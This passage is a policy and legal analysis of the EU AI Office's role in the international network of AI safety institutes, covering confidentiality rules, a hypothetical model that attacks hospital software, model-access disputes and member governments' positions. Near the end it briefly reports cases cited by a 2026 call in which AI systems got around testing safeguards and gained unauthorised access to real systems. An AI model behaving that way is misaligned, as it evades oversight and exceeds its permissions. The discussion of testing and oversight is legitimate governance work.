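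#### Exchange with "regulatory authorities"

Paragraph 5 of *Article 78* allows the Commission to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU) if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees enough confidentiality. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with any relevant international and trade agreements.

The Act doesn't define "regulatory authority". The term ordinarily means a body that makes or enforces rules, so the institutes outside the EU would not qualify, as far as their powers are known.

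The narrow reading is safer for the AI Office until a court decides otherwise. The drafters chose a narrower term when they could have written "public authorities" or "authorities", and a broad reading would weaken the protection that companies can expect when they answer a compulsory request. Someone could still argue for a broader meaning, since these institutes are public bodies and their work informs regulation.

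South Korea could qualify in part, because under a suitable arrangement the Commission could share information with the ministry that enforces South Korea's AI law. The terms of that arrangement would determine whether the ministry could pass the information on to the Korean institute.

The rules on sharing with third countries don't apply to France, which is an EU member state. The Act provides for confidential exchanges between the Commission and the national authorities responsible for applying it. INESIA, the French institute, would need a role in applying the Act before the AI Office could treat it differently from other research bodies, even though it is in the EU.

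Membership in the network doesn't satisfy paragraph 5 either. The mission statement isn't binding, so it can't guarantee that members will keep information confidential.

#### Warnings, consent and outside experts

Paragraph 4 leaves a little more room for sharing, because it preserves the Commission's existing rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". That phrase probably refers mainly to cooperation within the EU, since the paragraph names the Commission, the member states and the bodies that certify products. But the wording isn't limited to the EU, and a general warning would serve the Act's purpose.

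The AI Office could plausibly tell other members that current models can carry out a certain type of attack and advise them to test for it. Its legal position would be weaker if it named the model, and weaker still if it described how the company's safeguards had failed. Paragraph 4 preserves rights that the Commission has from other sources, so the office would need to identify such a right before relying on the paragraph.

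A developer can remove much of the difficulty by agreeing to the exchange, because the secrets are mostly its own. It could also send the same documents directly to the other institute. Both options require the developer's cooperation, and consent might not be enough if the information also concerned an investigation or another company.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, and the implementing regulation doesn't expressly exclude people who work for a foreign institute. Such an expert could see confidential material, but would have to protect it under Article 78 and could not share it with colleagues at their institute.

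When judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contract between the expert and the provider during at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff or resources. Institutes that test a company's models by agreement have the most relevant experience, but the agreement could count against their staff. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have such a contract, but the Commission's call for experts could add conditions.

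### What a warning from another member can start

The Act gives several groups a formal way to bring a problem to the AI Office. The scientific panel of independent experts can issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the provider, and national market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. The network's members are not among these groups, so the AI Office has no duty to respond to them.

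Other institutes can still send the AI Office a warning, and the office can act on it. Article 91 requires that a request for information be necessary for assessing compliance, but it doesn't restrict where the office's suspicion comes from. Newspaper reports about the summer incidents could have prompted a request, and so could a message from another institute.

The office can also conduct an evaluation. Article 92 lets it investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, so an alert is the main example but not a requirement. The panel could also examine another member's warning and turn it into a formal alert, but it would have to give its own reasons.

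The warning would be only a starting point, however serious it sounded. The AI Office would still have to establish several things:

- **The model:** the developer has placed it on the EU market, and it is a general-purpose model that falls under the rules on systemic risk. The version that the other member tested must also be close enough to the one available in the EU.
- **The danger:** the ability is real and could lead to large-scale harm in the EU. A score from an artificial test might not show this.
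- **The breach:** the developer failed to assess or reduce the risk properly. The Act doesn't prohibit a model from having a dangerous ability.
- **The fault:** for a fine, the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The network's institutes can help most in assessing the danger. They can rarely show that a company breached its obligations, because that depends on what the company knew, which tests it ran and how it responded. Most of this evidence is in the company's files, which the AI Office can demand.

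The office may also need help checking what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. An independent test by another network member could show the office what to check first.

### An invented case: a model that attacks hospital software

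In this imaginary case, an American company released a closed model called Larch in 2026 and sells it in the EU. Another member of the network, an institute outside the EU that has no regulatory powers, has tested Larch under a confidential agreement with the company. It finds that Larch can discover and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software, and it offers the AI Office its material in three stages.

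#### First, the test method

The institute sends its 40 tasks, the instructions for the model, the settings and the grading program, without mentioning Larch. The AI Office can accept all of this and immediately try the test on open models. It can later use the method to examine any provider, including the company behind Larch.

The office could sign up for Larch like an ordinary customer and run the test on it. Article 92 doesn't make clear whether this would count as an evaluation, which would require the office to consult the AI Board first. If the office intended to use the result against the company, it would be wise to consult the Board anyway.

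Ordinary access might not reveal much, because Larch's safeguards could block the hacking tasks. The office would probably need the deeper access it can demand under Article 92 to find out what the model can do without those safeguards.

If the institute sends the method and the AI Office later relies on the tasks in a case, the company's outside technical experts may be able to see them. The experts would have to keep the tasks secret, but the institute might worry about using them to test that company again.

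#### Then, the score

The institute now tells the AI Office that Larch solved 24 of the 40 tasks, which gives the office reason to question a particular company. The office could begin with a structured dialogue, the Act's term for a discussion before a formal step, or request information directly under Article 91. It might ask for the company's own cybersecurity tests, its risk assessment and a description of its safeguards.

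Article 91 would require the request to state its purpose, but not who prompted it. The company might guess who did, especially if it had given only one or two institutes early access.

The score could not prove a breach. The institute might have tested an early version, or switched off safeguards that work well in the product. The company might also have found the same ability itself and dealt with it properly, as the Act requires.

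The institute's agreement with the company may prohibit it from revealing the score, and the AI Act doesn't release the institute from that agreement. The AI Office would need to know about any such restriction before deciding how to use the information.

#### Finally, the transcripts

AI Office staff can use the transcripts to check whether the attacks worked, how much help the model received and whether a faulty test machine distorted the score. Their findings could persuade the office to run its own evaluation of Larch. It could do so without first finding the company's answers insufficient, because it would be investigating a systemic risk.

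The office would then consult the Board, and the Commission would issue a decision specifying the access it needed and the deadline. The Commission could ask the company to reduce the risk only if the office's own evaluation under Article 92 raised serious concerns, so the institute's transcripts alone would not be enough.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must find both an urgent risk of serious damage and what appears at first sight to be an infringement. The transcripts might be strong evidence of the danger, but the Commission would still need some evidence that the company had neglected its duties.

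The company or its advisers could also see the transcripts. If the Commission opened proceedings and sent the company its preliminary findings, the company would have a right to see the documents cited in them, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see the whole file without redactions, under strict terms, but could not show it to the company's own staff.

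Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies information for such proceedings agrees to this access. That wording less clearly covers the institute's transcripts if it sent them months earlier as part of a research exchange, but the company's outside experts can normally see everything on the file, regardless of why it was sent.

The institute would have two possible protections. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if disclosure would do more harm than good. The right of access also excludes confidential information and correspondence of certain public bodies, including "other competent authorities". The regulation doesn't define that phrase, so a research institute could not safely assume it qualifies. The Commission may still disclose material from those bodies if it needs it to prove an infringement.

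#### The same case in reverse

Now suppose the AI Office discovers the danger during an evaluation under Article 92, and the foreign institute asks for the same three things.

The AI Office can share its method if it first removes anything that reveals how Larch works internally. It may want to finish testing before it shares the method, so that the company doesn't learn the tasks too early.

The AI Office should normally withhold the score, because it obtained the score through compulsory access and releasing it could harm both the company and the investigation. If it has a legal basis, the office could warn more generally that some models can now attack hospital software. It could discuss the score itself once the Commission had published it, or if the company consented and doing so would not harm the investigation.

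The transcripts are the hardest to share, since they may reveal the model's hidden reasoning or the design of its safeguards. The office would need the company's consent to give them to an institute that has no regulatory powers. It might be able to give them to a foreign regulator under a confidentiality arrangement.

Given only the method, the institute could still run the test itself if it had its own access to Larch. It would get its own score and transcripts without receiving any of the company's secrets from the AI Office. This would take time and money, but it would also provide an independent check.

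If Larch were an open model that the AI Office had tested on its own computers, the office could share all three much more easily. It would still have to consider any investigation and whether the transcripts contained instructions criminals could use.

### Which activities the AI Office can join

| Activity | Can the AI Office join? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developing test methods and guidance | Fully | It must leave out companies' secrets |
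| Testing openly available models together | Fully | An investigation could delay publication |
| Discussing published reports and decisions | Fully | None specific to the AI Act |
| Testing a closed model by agreement with its developer | In part | The developer must consent to sharing, and a finding could lead to enforcement |
| Receiving warnings, scores and transcripts | In part | It can act on them, but can't promise that the developer's side will never see them |
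| Warning members about a danger found in its own evaluation | In part | It needs a legal basis and must protect confidential details |
| Giving a research institute a developer's confidential files | Not at all without consent | Article 78(5) covers only regulatory authorities |
| Demanding information or access on another member's behalf | Not at all | Its powers exist to enforce the AI Act |

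## Does a regulator's presence make others share less?

There is no public evidence that any developer or institute has withheld information from the network because the EU belongs to it. The worry that some might is still reasonable, because most members can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the EU can fine that developer.

### The worry, step by step

The argument has four steps, and each makes an assumption:

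1. A developer lets an institute test its model by agreement. This assumes that the developer can refuse, and would refuse if testing became riskier for it.
2. The institute passes its findings to the other members. This assumes that confidential findings travel through the network at all.
3. The AI Office learns of a problem and uses the information against the developer. This assumes that the office would not have found out anyway.
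4. Developers see this coming and offer institutes less. This assumes that the EU's seat weighs more with them than their other reasons for granting or refusing access.

An institute might also hold back before any company complains, simply to protect a relationship it depends on.

### Developers can refuse

According to Araujo and colleagues, journalists reported in 2024 that companies had failed to give UK AISI the access it wanted, though the institute denied this. A clearer case came in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to approved partners. UK AISI did not test it first, although comparable American organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute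 before launch.

Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, while the lawyer Preston Byrne blamed British rules on online speech. None of them blamed the EU's membership in the network. UK AISI cannot fine anyone, so an institute can evidently lose access even if it is not a regulator.

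Araujo and colleagues think that most institutes are probably better off without regulatory duties. They distinguish the AI Office from the others because its mandate is broader and because, in 2024, it was the only such body whose work was explicitly tied to a regulatory process. They see this as a natural result of the AI Act and do not argue that it makes the office a bad partner. They do expect companies to resist the spread of sensitive model data across several jurisdictions, since each additional holder is another place from which it could leak. That objection would apply equally to a network made up only of research institutes.

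### What institutes have shared

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that the British and American institutes ask two questions before sharing something with the network: does it contain a company's proprietary information, and could it help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems if it leaked? Thurnherr recommended sharing it if both answers are no, withholding it for now if either is a clear yes, and deciding unclear cases one by one.

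| Thurnherr's category | Examples | Known exchanges in the network |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers", to share by default | Standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of incidents | The risk assessment statement, testing guidance, British and Singaporean software |
| "Gray Area", to decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results for released models, early research, forecasts | Detailed methods and results, for openly available models |
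| "High Trust", to withhold by default | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | None |

Most of the known exchanges involve the kind of information Thurnherr thinks should be shared by default. The joint tests went further, but used only openly available models.

The UK and the United States were already sharing sensitive findings with each other before the network's launch, which counts against treating its lack of confidential exchanges as evidence that a regulator's presence deters sharing. According to CSIS, the two countries agreed to work closely together in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. Araujo and colleagues report that the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that year, and that the American institute received the results. Thurnherr recommends keeping this channel open,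 since information too sensitive for ten members may be safe with one trusted partner.

Thurnherr gives two main reasons for caution about sharing. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may stop if an institute spreads their secrets, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. A leaked test method could show criminals how to elicit a dangerous ability, and leaked results could point rivals towards promising research. Thurnherr does not list a recipient's power to fine companies as a reason, though it would presumably make them more nervous. Thurnherr even suggests that legal powers could ease the problem, because institutes able to demand information would depend less on companies' goodwill.

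According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute withholds some test details to prevent misuse and to keep test questions out of models' training data. Those reasons don't concern regulators either.

### What the AI Office can find out by itself

Excluding the EU from the network would hide little from the AI Office, partly because some institutes publish their results. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI publicly reported that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

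Companies also deal with the office directly. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them in the year before its powers began. It receives test results under the Code of Practice, and in its first formal requests it asked about external evaluation. A company that has received a report from UK AISI may therefore have to give that report to the office whether or not the EU belongs to the network.

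This could discourage companies from inviting outside testers, since the office cannot demand a report that doesn't exist. But that would be an effect of the AI Act, not of the EU's membership in the network. The Code also counters this incentive by normally requiring signatories to have outside evaluators test their most advanced models.

The AI Office could learn the most from the network about models that have not yet reached the market. The Act's research exemption may prevent the office from questioning a developer when another institute already has results. A developer would have good reason to worry that the office could get those results through the network. Thurnherr, however, would keep such results out of the network by default because they might leak, and an institute that follows this advice also keeps them from the EU.

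### The dispute over Mythos

The EU's long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model is the closest thing to a test of how developers respond to European regulation. UK AISI tested the model in April 2026. The Decoder reported that it was unclear at the time whether the AI Office had access, and that the office's officials did not answer the question. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

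A British research body thus got the model quickly while the EU waited, which fits the worry. But there are other good explanations:

- **American export controls:** Washington restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to access following the ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).
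- **Limited distribution:** Germany's cybersecurity agency could not test the model in April either, The Decoder reported, although it does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- **Doubtful legal duties:** The law firm CMS thought it unclear whether the AI Act covered the model at that stage, in CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Anthropic may simply have had no obligation to provide it.

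European regulation does not deter every developer from sharing. Under the same law, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still holding back, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ENISA also received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

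Being a regulator may even have helped the EU get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Before August, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would use its new powers to obtain access if necessary. The Commission has not disclosed whether this pressure led Anthropic to agree.

The dispute is also only indirect evidence, because it concerns what a developer gave the EU, while the worry is about what developers give everyone else. Anthropic let UK AISI test the Mythos preview less than four months before the AI Office's powers were due to begin. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, a month after those powers had begun. Mythos 5.1 is the exception, and the published explanations for it concern Washington and London.

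No developer has publicly refused a test because of the EU's seat, and no institute has reported losing access for that reason. This is only weak evidence that the effect does not exist, because access agreements are often confidential and a company can decline to offer a model without giving a reason. Comparing joint tests from before and after August 2026, when the powers began, would be more informative, but members have published no joint tests since then.

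### Four levels of cooperation

A policy brief from Oxford offers a way to manage the risk. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, sort the possible joint work of the AI Office and UK AISI into four levels:

- **Collaboration** means solving a problem together. It suits work that is urgent or too large for one body and involves little sensitive information, such as testing released models.
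- **Coordination** means that each body adapts its own work to fit the other's. They could agree on who evaluates which systems, or measure performance in compatible ways.
- **Communication** means exchanging information without expecting the other side to change what it does. The brief recommends this for incident reports, because the two bodies may define an incident differently.
- **Separation** means working independently. It is best when the information is sensitive, cooperation would cost more than it is worth, or the two sides have different priorities. Tests of unreleased models for threats to national security are one example.

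The third joint exercise, published four months after the brief, largely followed this pattern. The AI Office and UK AISI worked closely together on hacking tests, but the models were open.

The brief tells officials to bear in mind that UK AISI holds companies' proprietary information and that the AI Office is a regulator, but it does not explain what should follow from this. It argues for separation on the grounds that a secret becomes less safe as more people hold it. Thurnherr's own paper raises the same concern about leaks, but the two works are not independent, since Thurnherr also led the brief. Both are proposals rather than studies of how companies behave.

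Some of the brief's suggestions would bring the two roles closer together. It says that UK AISI's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks could help companies show that they comply with the AI Act, and that the two bodies might recognise each other's evaluation results. A company could then take one test instead of two, but it would know that the result of a voluntary UK test could count against it under the AI Act. Mutual recognition would therefore create the link between testing and enforcement that underlies the worry about sharing. The brief does not discuss how companies might react.

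The brief also proposes paying researchers to spend time at both UK AISI and the AI Office. This would spread expertise, but a researcher who had seen a company's secrets at UK AISI would need clear rules about which AI Office cases to avoid.

### The case for having a regulator present

#### Fewer duplicate tests

If ten governments each demand a different proof of safety, companies have to pay for ten sets of tests. CSIS argues that common definitions and methods would reduce this cost and make it easier to sell AI products abroad. Governments could still set different limits, as they do for cars and aircraft, but they would measure safety in the same way. Microsoft supported the CSIS paper and would benefit from fewer tests, but the point is still sound. It applies especially to the EU, because the EU is a regulator, and companies can't ignore a regulator's preferred method as easily as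 a research institute's.

However, common methods save money only if regulators rely on them. There is no public case of the AI Office accepting another member's test in place of its own. Even with an agreed method, a company and the AI Office could get different scores, as teams did in the joint exercises.

#### Findings that lead to action

UK AISI can warn developers but cannot make them respond. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

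Voluntary access may also affect what institutes are willing to report. Adan and colleagues draw on work by Meredith Whittaker, who argues that researchers who rely on the industry's resources face pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill faces similar pressure. A regulator that can demand access has less reason to be lenient, so its presence could make the network less dependent on the companies it studies.

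A company may not volunteer a second model if the first one led to a fine. Confidentiality agreements and EU law also limit what members can pass on and how the office can use it. In most cases, the office does not need the network for enforcement, since it can question the company directly.

#### Rules by people who know the tests

A regulator that has never run a test may ask for something impossible or put too much trust in a score. In the network, AI Office staff can learn from more experienced testers, who can also point out flaws in proposed rules. CSIS saw an advantage for the United States too. Almost all the developers of the most powerful models were American, and sharing the network with the AI Office would let American experts argue for good practice before the EU finalized its Code.

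This kind of influence could also weaken rules if governments used it to protect their own companies, though there is no proof that the network shaped the Code.

The network can improve methods and inform rules without using company secrets, so this work gives developers no reason to withdraw. The conflict arises only when an institute passes on what it has learned in confidence about a particular company's model. This information would help enforcement most, but sharing it would also give developers the most reason to stop cooperating.

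## How have other members regarded the EU's presence?

No member government appears to have publicly objected to the EU's seat in the network, or to have welcomed it for bringing in a regulator. Governments have instead commented on related subjects, such as foreign regulation and general cooperation with the Commission. Their actions are better evidence of their attitudes. Singapore and Canada have agreed to work with the AI Office on AI safety, Japan has promised an arrangement with the EU, and the UK has run tests alongside the office. Commentators have inferred members' attitudes mostly from the institutions' different roles rather than from officials' statements.

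### The United States

The United States did more than any other country to bring the EU in. It named the EU as a member in September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force, so American officials knew they were inviting a future regulator. The Departments of Commerce and State then hosted the network's launch. In its fact sheet for the launch, the Commerce Department said it hoped the network would "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

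The department did not mention the AI Act, but the EU had just adopted one of the largest parts of any such patchwork. A network without the EU could have done little to align European and American testing methods, so the department's aim gave the United States a reason to want the Commission to take part, whatever it thought of the law.

The United States also kept its most sensitive testing outside the network. On the same day, it announced a taskforce to test models for national security risks, including nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats. The US institute led the taskforce, and the other members were American bodies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, so the EU's membership in the network gave the Commission no part in that work.

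#### The instructions of June 2025

The tone changed under the Trump administration. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US institute would become US CAISI and gave it six tasks (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Most concern testing, security and voluntary standards. The last is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". US CAISI is also supposed to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

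The regulation Lutnick had in mind may well have been the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply two months later, and many of the companies affected were American. But Lutnick named no foreign law or government and did not mention the network, and other countries, including South Korea, were also preparing rules.

An official can oppose a law without opposing a regulator's presence at technical meetings. Officials who have to resist burdensome foreign rules have good reason to meet the people who will enforce them. CSIS made a similar point in 2024, when it saw the network as a chance for American experts to influence European practice.

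US CAISI's conduct since then does not suggest that it wanted to avoid the AI Office. It skipped the July 2025 joint test, for unknown reasons, but attended that month's meeting in Vancouver and hosted the next one.

#### "American values"

In February 2026 NIST, the agency that houses US CAISI, said the centre takes part in the network because it wants technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST linked these aims to Lutnick's instructions and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, and said US CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests.

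"Authoritarian influence" describes China more naturally than the EU. "American values" is vaguer, and a European reader could take it as a criticism of the EU's approach, but NIST did not contrast the two and listed the EU among the members without comment.

NIST was pleased with the network's results. It credited US CAISI with founding the group and said that the members' early consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts. Five months later, members based much of their testing guide on a NIST draft. This suited Washington, because a European regulator had joined in recommending methods that American officials had largely written. That may help explain why the United States has stayed in a group with the AI Office while criticising foreign regulation, though no official has given this reason.

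The United States has been much clearer about binding international rules than about the EU's presence. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), in September 2026 the United States did not think that AI needed global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the United Nations. The network is compatible with the American position because it can't bind anyone.

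### Arrangements with the AI Office

#### Singapore

Singapore has the most detailed known arrangement. Its digital ministry (MDDI) and DG CONNECT announced it on 20 November 2024, the day the San Francisco meeting opened. Joseph Leong, the ministry's most senior official, signed for Singapore, and Roberto Viola signed for the Commission. The arrangement covers the AI Office, Singapore's institute and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) lists six areas of cooperation:

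- **Information:** exchanging expertise on technologies, governance frameworks, tools and evaluations.
- **Testing:** jointly assessing the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose AI models, including problems that arise once people use them.
- **Tools:** developing benchmarks and other ways to evaluate these models.
- **Standards:** working on standardisation for general-purpose AI.
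- **Research:** running joint projects on making AI systems safer.
- **Trends:** sharing views on where the technology is going.

Singapore and the EU's AI Office presented their agreement as support for the network. It goes beyond testing, because they agreed to discuss how they govern AI as well as how they measure it. Singapore evidently did not see the AI Act as a reason to avoid working with the office. However, the announcement does not include the confidentiality guarantee that EU law requires for sharing developers' protected files abroad.

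Singapore signed an agreement with the UK in the same month. MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* describes similar aims, including research, information sharing and best practice. Singapore was therefore willing to make such agreements both with a future regulator and with a government whose institute has no regulatory powers.

It is less clear how much the arrangement with the EU has produced. When Henna Virkkunen and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met in Brussels in December 2025, they "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" it, according to MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025). That is cautious language for an arrangement already a year old, though diplomats often describe ongoing work this way. No joint test by the two sides alone is publicly known.

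The ministers' one specific idea was to explore exchanges on evaluating language models, which might involve an EU consortium for language technologies and SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages. They also said they appreciated earlier exchanges about their rules on online safety. In that field, at least, Singapore has found it useful to exchange views with the EU as a regulator.

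#### Canada

Virkkunen and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI in December 2025, according to the EEAS's *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*. In the joint statement from their meeting, the two sides promised to "deepen bilateral engagement" between the two network members, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the AI Office, and left open the possibility of a more detailed plan for joint research.

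The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) also commits both sides to continue cooperating in the network. It lists this commitment alongside exchanges on AI standards and on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Canada was therefore willing to discuss research and regulation with the EU in the same partnership. The promise to deepen the work implies that the two bodies were already in contact, but the statement describes no joint project.

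#### Japan

At a meeting in Tokyo in May 2025, Japan and the EU committed to signing an administrative agreement on AI in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU and Japan deepen AI cooperation under new digital pact*. A year later they committed to concluding a "Cooperation Arrangement" on AI research, innovation and safety, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation*. This may be the same agreement under another name, and it is unclear whether they have signed it since.

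The second promise came from a meeting in Brussels on 5 May 2026. Virkkunen chaired it with two Japanese ministers and a parliamentary vice-minister from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, according to the *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The economy ministry's participation suggests that the officials who oversee Japan's AI Safety Institute support closer work with the EU. The delay suggests that this work was not urgent, or that the two sides found the details difficult.

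### Canada's list of trusted recipients

Canada has also come closest to addressing the worry that others share less when a regulator is present. In its 2026 article on what evaluators should disclose, ISED, the innovation ministry, considers test results that document ways to jailbreak a model. Publishing these results would give criminals instructions, so ISED suggests that evaluators could instead send them securely to "trustworthy parties" that work to make AI safer in the public interest, such as the model's developer and government institutions "like the members of the international Network".

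ISED makes no exception for the EU. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the same article links to the AI Office's contribution. ISED also describes the network's organisations as impartial third parties well suited to keeping test questions secret, so that developers can't train their models on them. It includes "independent oversight bodies" among the trusted actors that may receive more sensitive information, and mentions regulators among the people who need good reports of test results.

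This is the most direct evidence that another member regards the AI Office as a suitable partner for sensitive work. However, ISED was giving general advice on what evaluators "could" do, and did not report that Canada had sent the AI Office anything. The advice also sets conditions. For test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, for example, ISED recommends careful vetting and sharing only with recipients that need the material, so membership in the network would not be enough. ISED also did not discuss what happens if a recipient can fine the developer.

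### The United Kingdom

As far as the public record shows, the UK has done more technical work with the AI Office than any other member has. It was the office's partner on the risk assessment statement and the cybersecurity tests. As the network's coordinator, it still lists the EU like any other member.

British officials have not said publicly whether they consider the office's enforcement role an advantage or a problem. Their willingness to work with it in 2025 shows that they found a future regulator acceptable as a partner for tests on open models. They might view tests on a closed model differently.

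Researchers outside government have been more willing to describe the relationship. In March 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues called the two bodies "strategically aligned" and recommended that they prepare for international meetings together, hoping this would give Europe more influence over standards while the United States and China competed. They also noted that relations between the United States and the EU over technology rules had become more strained at the Paris summit, where the United States and the UK declined to sign the closing statement.

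That last point fits poorly with the idea of a natural alliance between London and Brussels. The brief does not report what British officials thought. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote it, later worked on the EU's Code of Practice, although the brief states that the two projects were unrelated.

The brief also described a large gap in experience. UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by then, while the AI Office had done no technical evaluations. British testers may therefore have seen the office more as a beginner in their field than as a regulator. According to the brief, joint testing would become more promising once the office had its technical unit in place.

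The paper cited the UK's agreements with the American and Singaporean institutes but no similar agreement between UK AISI and the AI Office. It is unclear whether the two have signed one since.

### Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea

These four governments have published even less about the EU's membership. Australia described the 2025 cybersecurity tests without commenting on the AI Office's other role. Kenya's view is unknown, and there is no record of its institute working with the AI Office on the same tasks.

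Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, often speaks to the press about the network, but none of Kim's known remarks concern the Commission. South Korea may find a regulator's presence less unusual than other members do, because its own institute works under a ministry that enforces an AI law. This is only an inference from how the country organises its institutions.

France is in a different position because the AI Office supervises French developers. A French official who disliked the office's approach could object more directly in other forums, such as the AI Board, than through the network. France has not publicly explained how it sees the division of work between its own seat and the Commission's.

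### Did views change as governments moved towards binding rules?

In September 2026, several members publicly supported compulsory testing. Leaders and ministers from Europe, Africa, Asia and elsewhere signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first signatories included five of the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, through its president, Ursula von der Leyen.

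They asked companies to adopt safety measures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN members consider a new international institution that could set standards, help verify that countries follow them, and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels.

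Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission as signatories. The Finnish list of 21 September names 21 national leaders and ministers but only 20 countries, because two of them are from Finland. The United States, the UK, France and Japan had not signed, and South Korea was also not on the list. France's absence made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The call remained open to other leaders, so some may have joined later.

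By signing, the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore accepted in principle that testing should not depend entirely on a company's goodwill, although testing by their own institutes does. This brought them closer to the EU's position, but they addressed the demand to companies and did not say which authority should enforce it.

The change probably had little to do with the AI Office. The signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission, and their call does not mention the office or the network. By then the office had held its enforcement powers for only seven weeks, too little time for other governments to judge how it used them.

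#### The Paris Declaration

Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026, along with five other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The text, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), refers to the September call as part of the groundwork for cooperation. France, Japan and the UK were therefore willing to endorse the call as a useful step, although they had not been among its first signatories.

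The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and accepted that those authorities should oversee developers. They gave the network the narrower role of making evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Under this plan, the AI Office does both measurement and supervision.

The declaration also covers information that the network has mostly not dealt with. Its signatories supported faster exchange of reports about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI systems. They agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help, and did not ask the network to do this work. They gave no reason, so this doesn't show that they wanted to keep such reports from the AI Office.

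The Commission is not listed among the signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), though France, Finland and the Netherlands signed as individual countries. The French presidency published the text without explaining the Commission's absence. It may be absent because the list is for heads of state and government and for companies, although von der Leyen had signed the September call with national leaders.

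The table lists the arrangements and signatures of the other nine members. "Unknown" means an arrangement may exist, and "not listed" refers to the signatories published in September and November 2026.

| Member | AI safety arrangement with the Commission | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Unknown | Signed | Not listed |
| Canada | Memorandum on AI and a pledge to deepen work with the AI Office, 2025 | Signed | Signed |
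| France | Unknown, but bound by the AI Act as an EU country | Not listed | Signed |
| Japan | Promised in 2025 and 2026 | Not listed | Signed |
| Kenya | Unknown | Signed | Not listed |
| Singapore | Administrative arrangement, 2024 | Signed | Not listed |
| South Korea | Unknown | Not listed | Not listed |
| United Kingdom | Unknown | Not listed | Signed |
| United States | Technical dialogue, 2024 | Not listed | Not listed |

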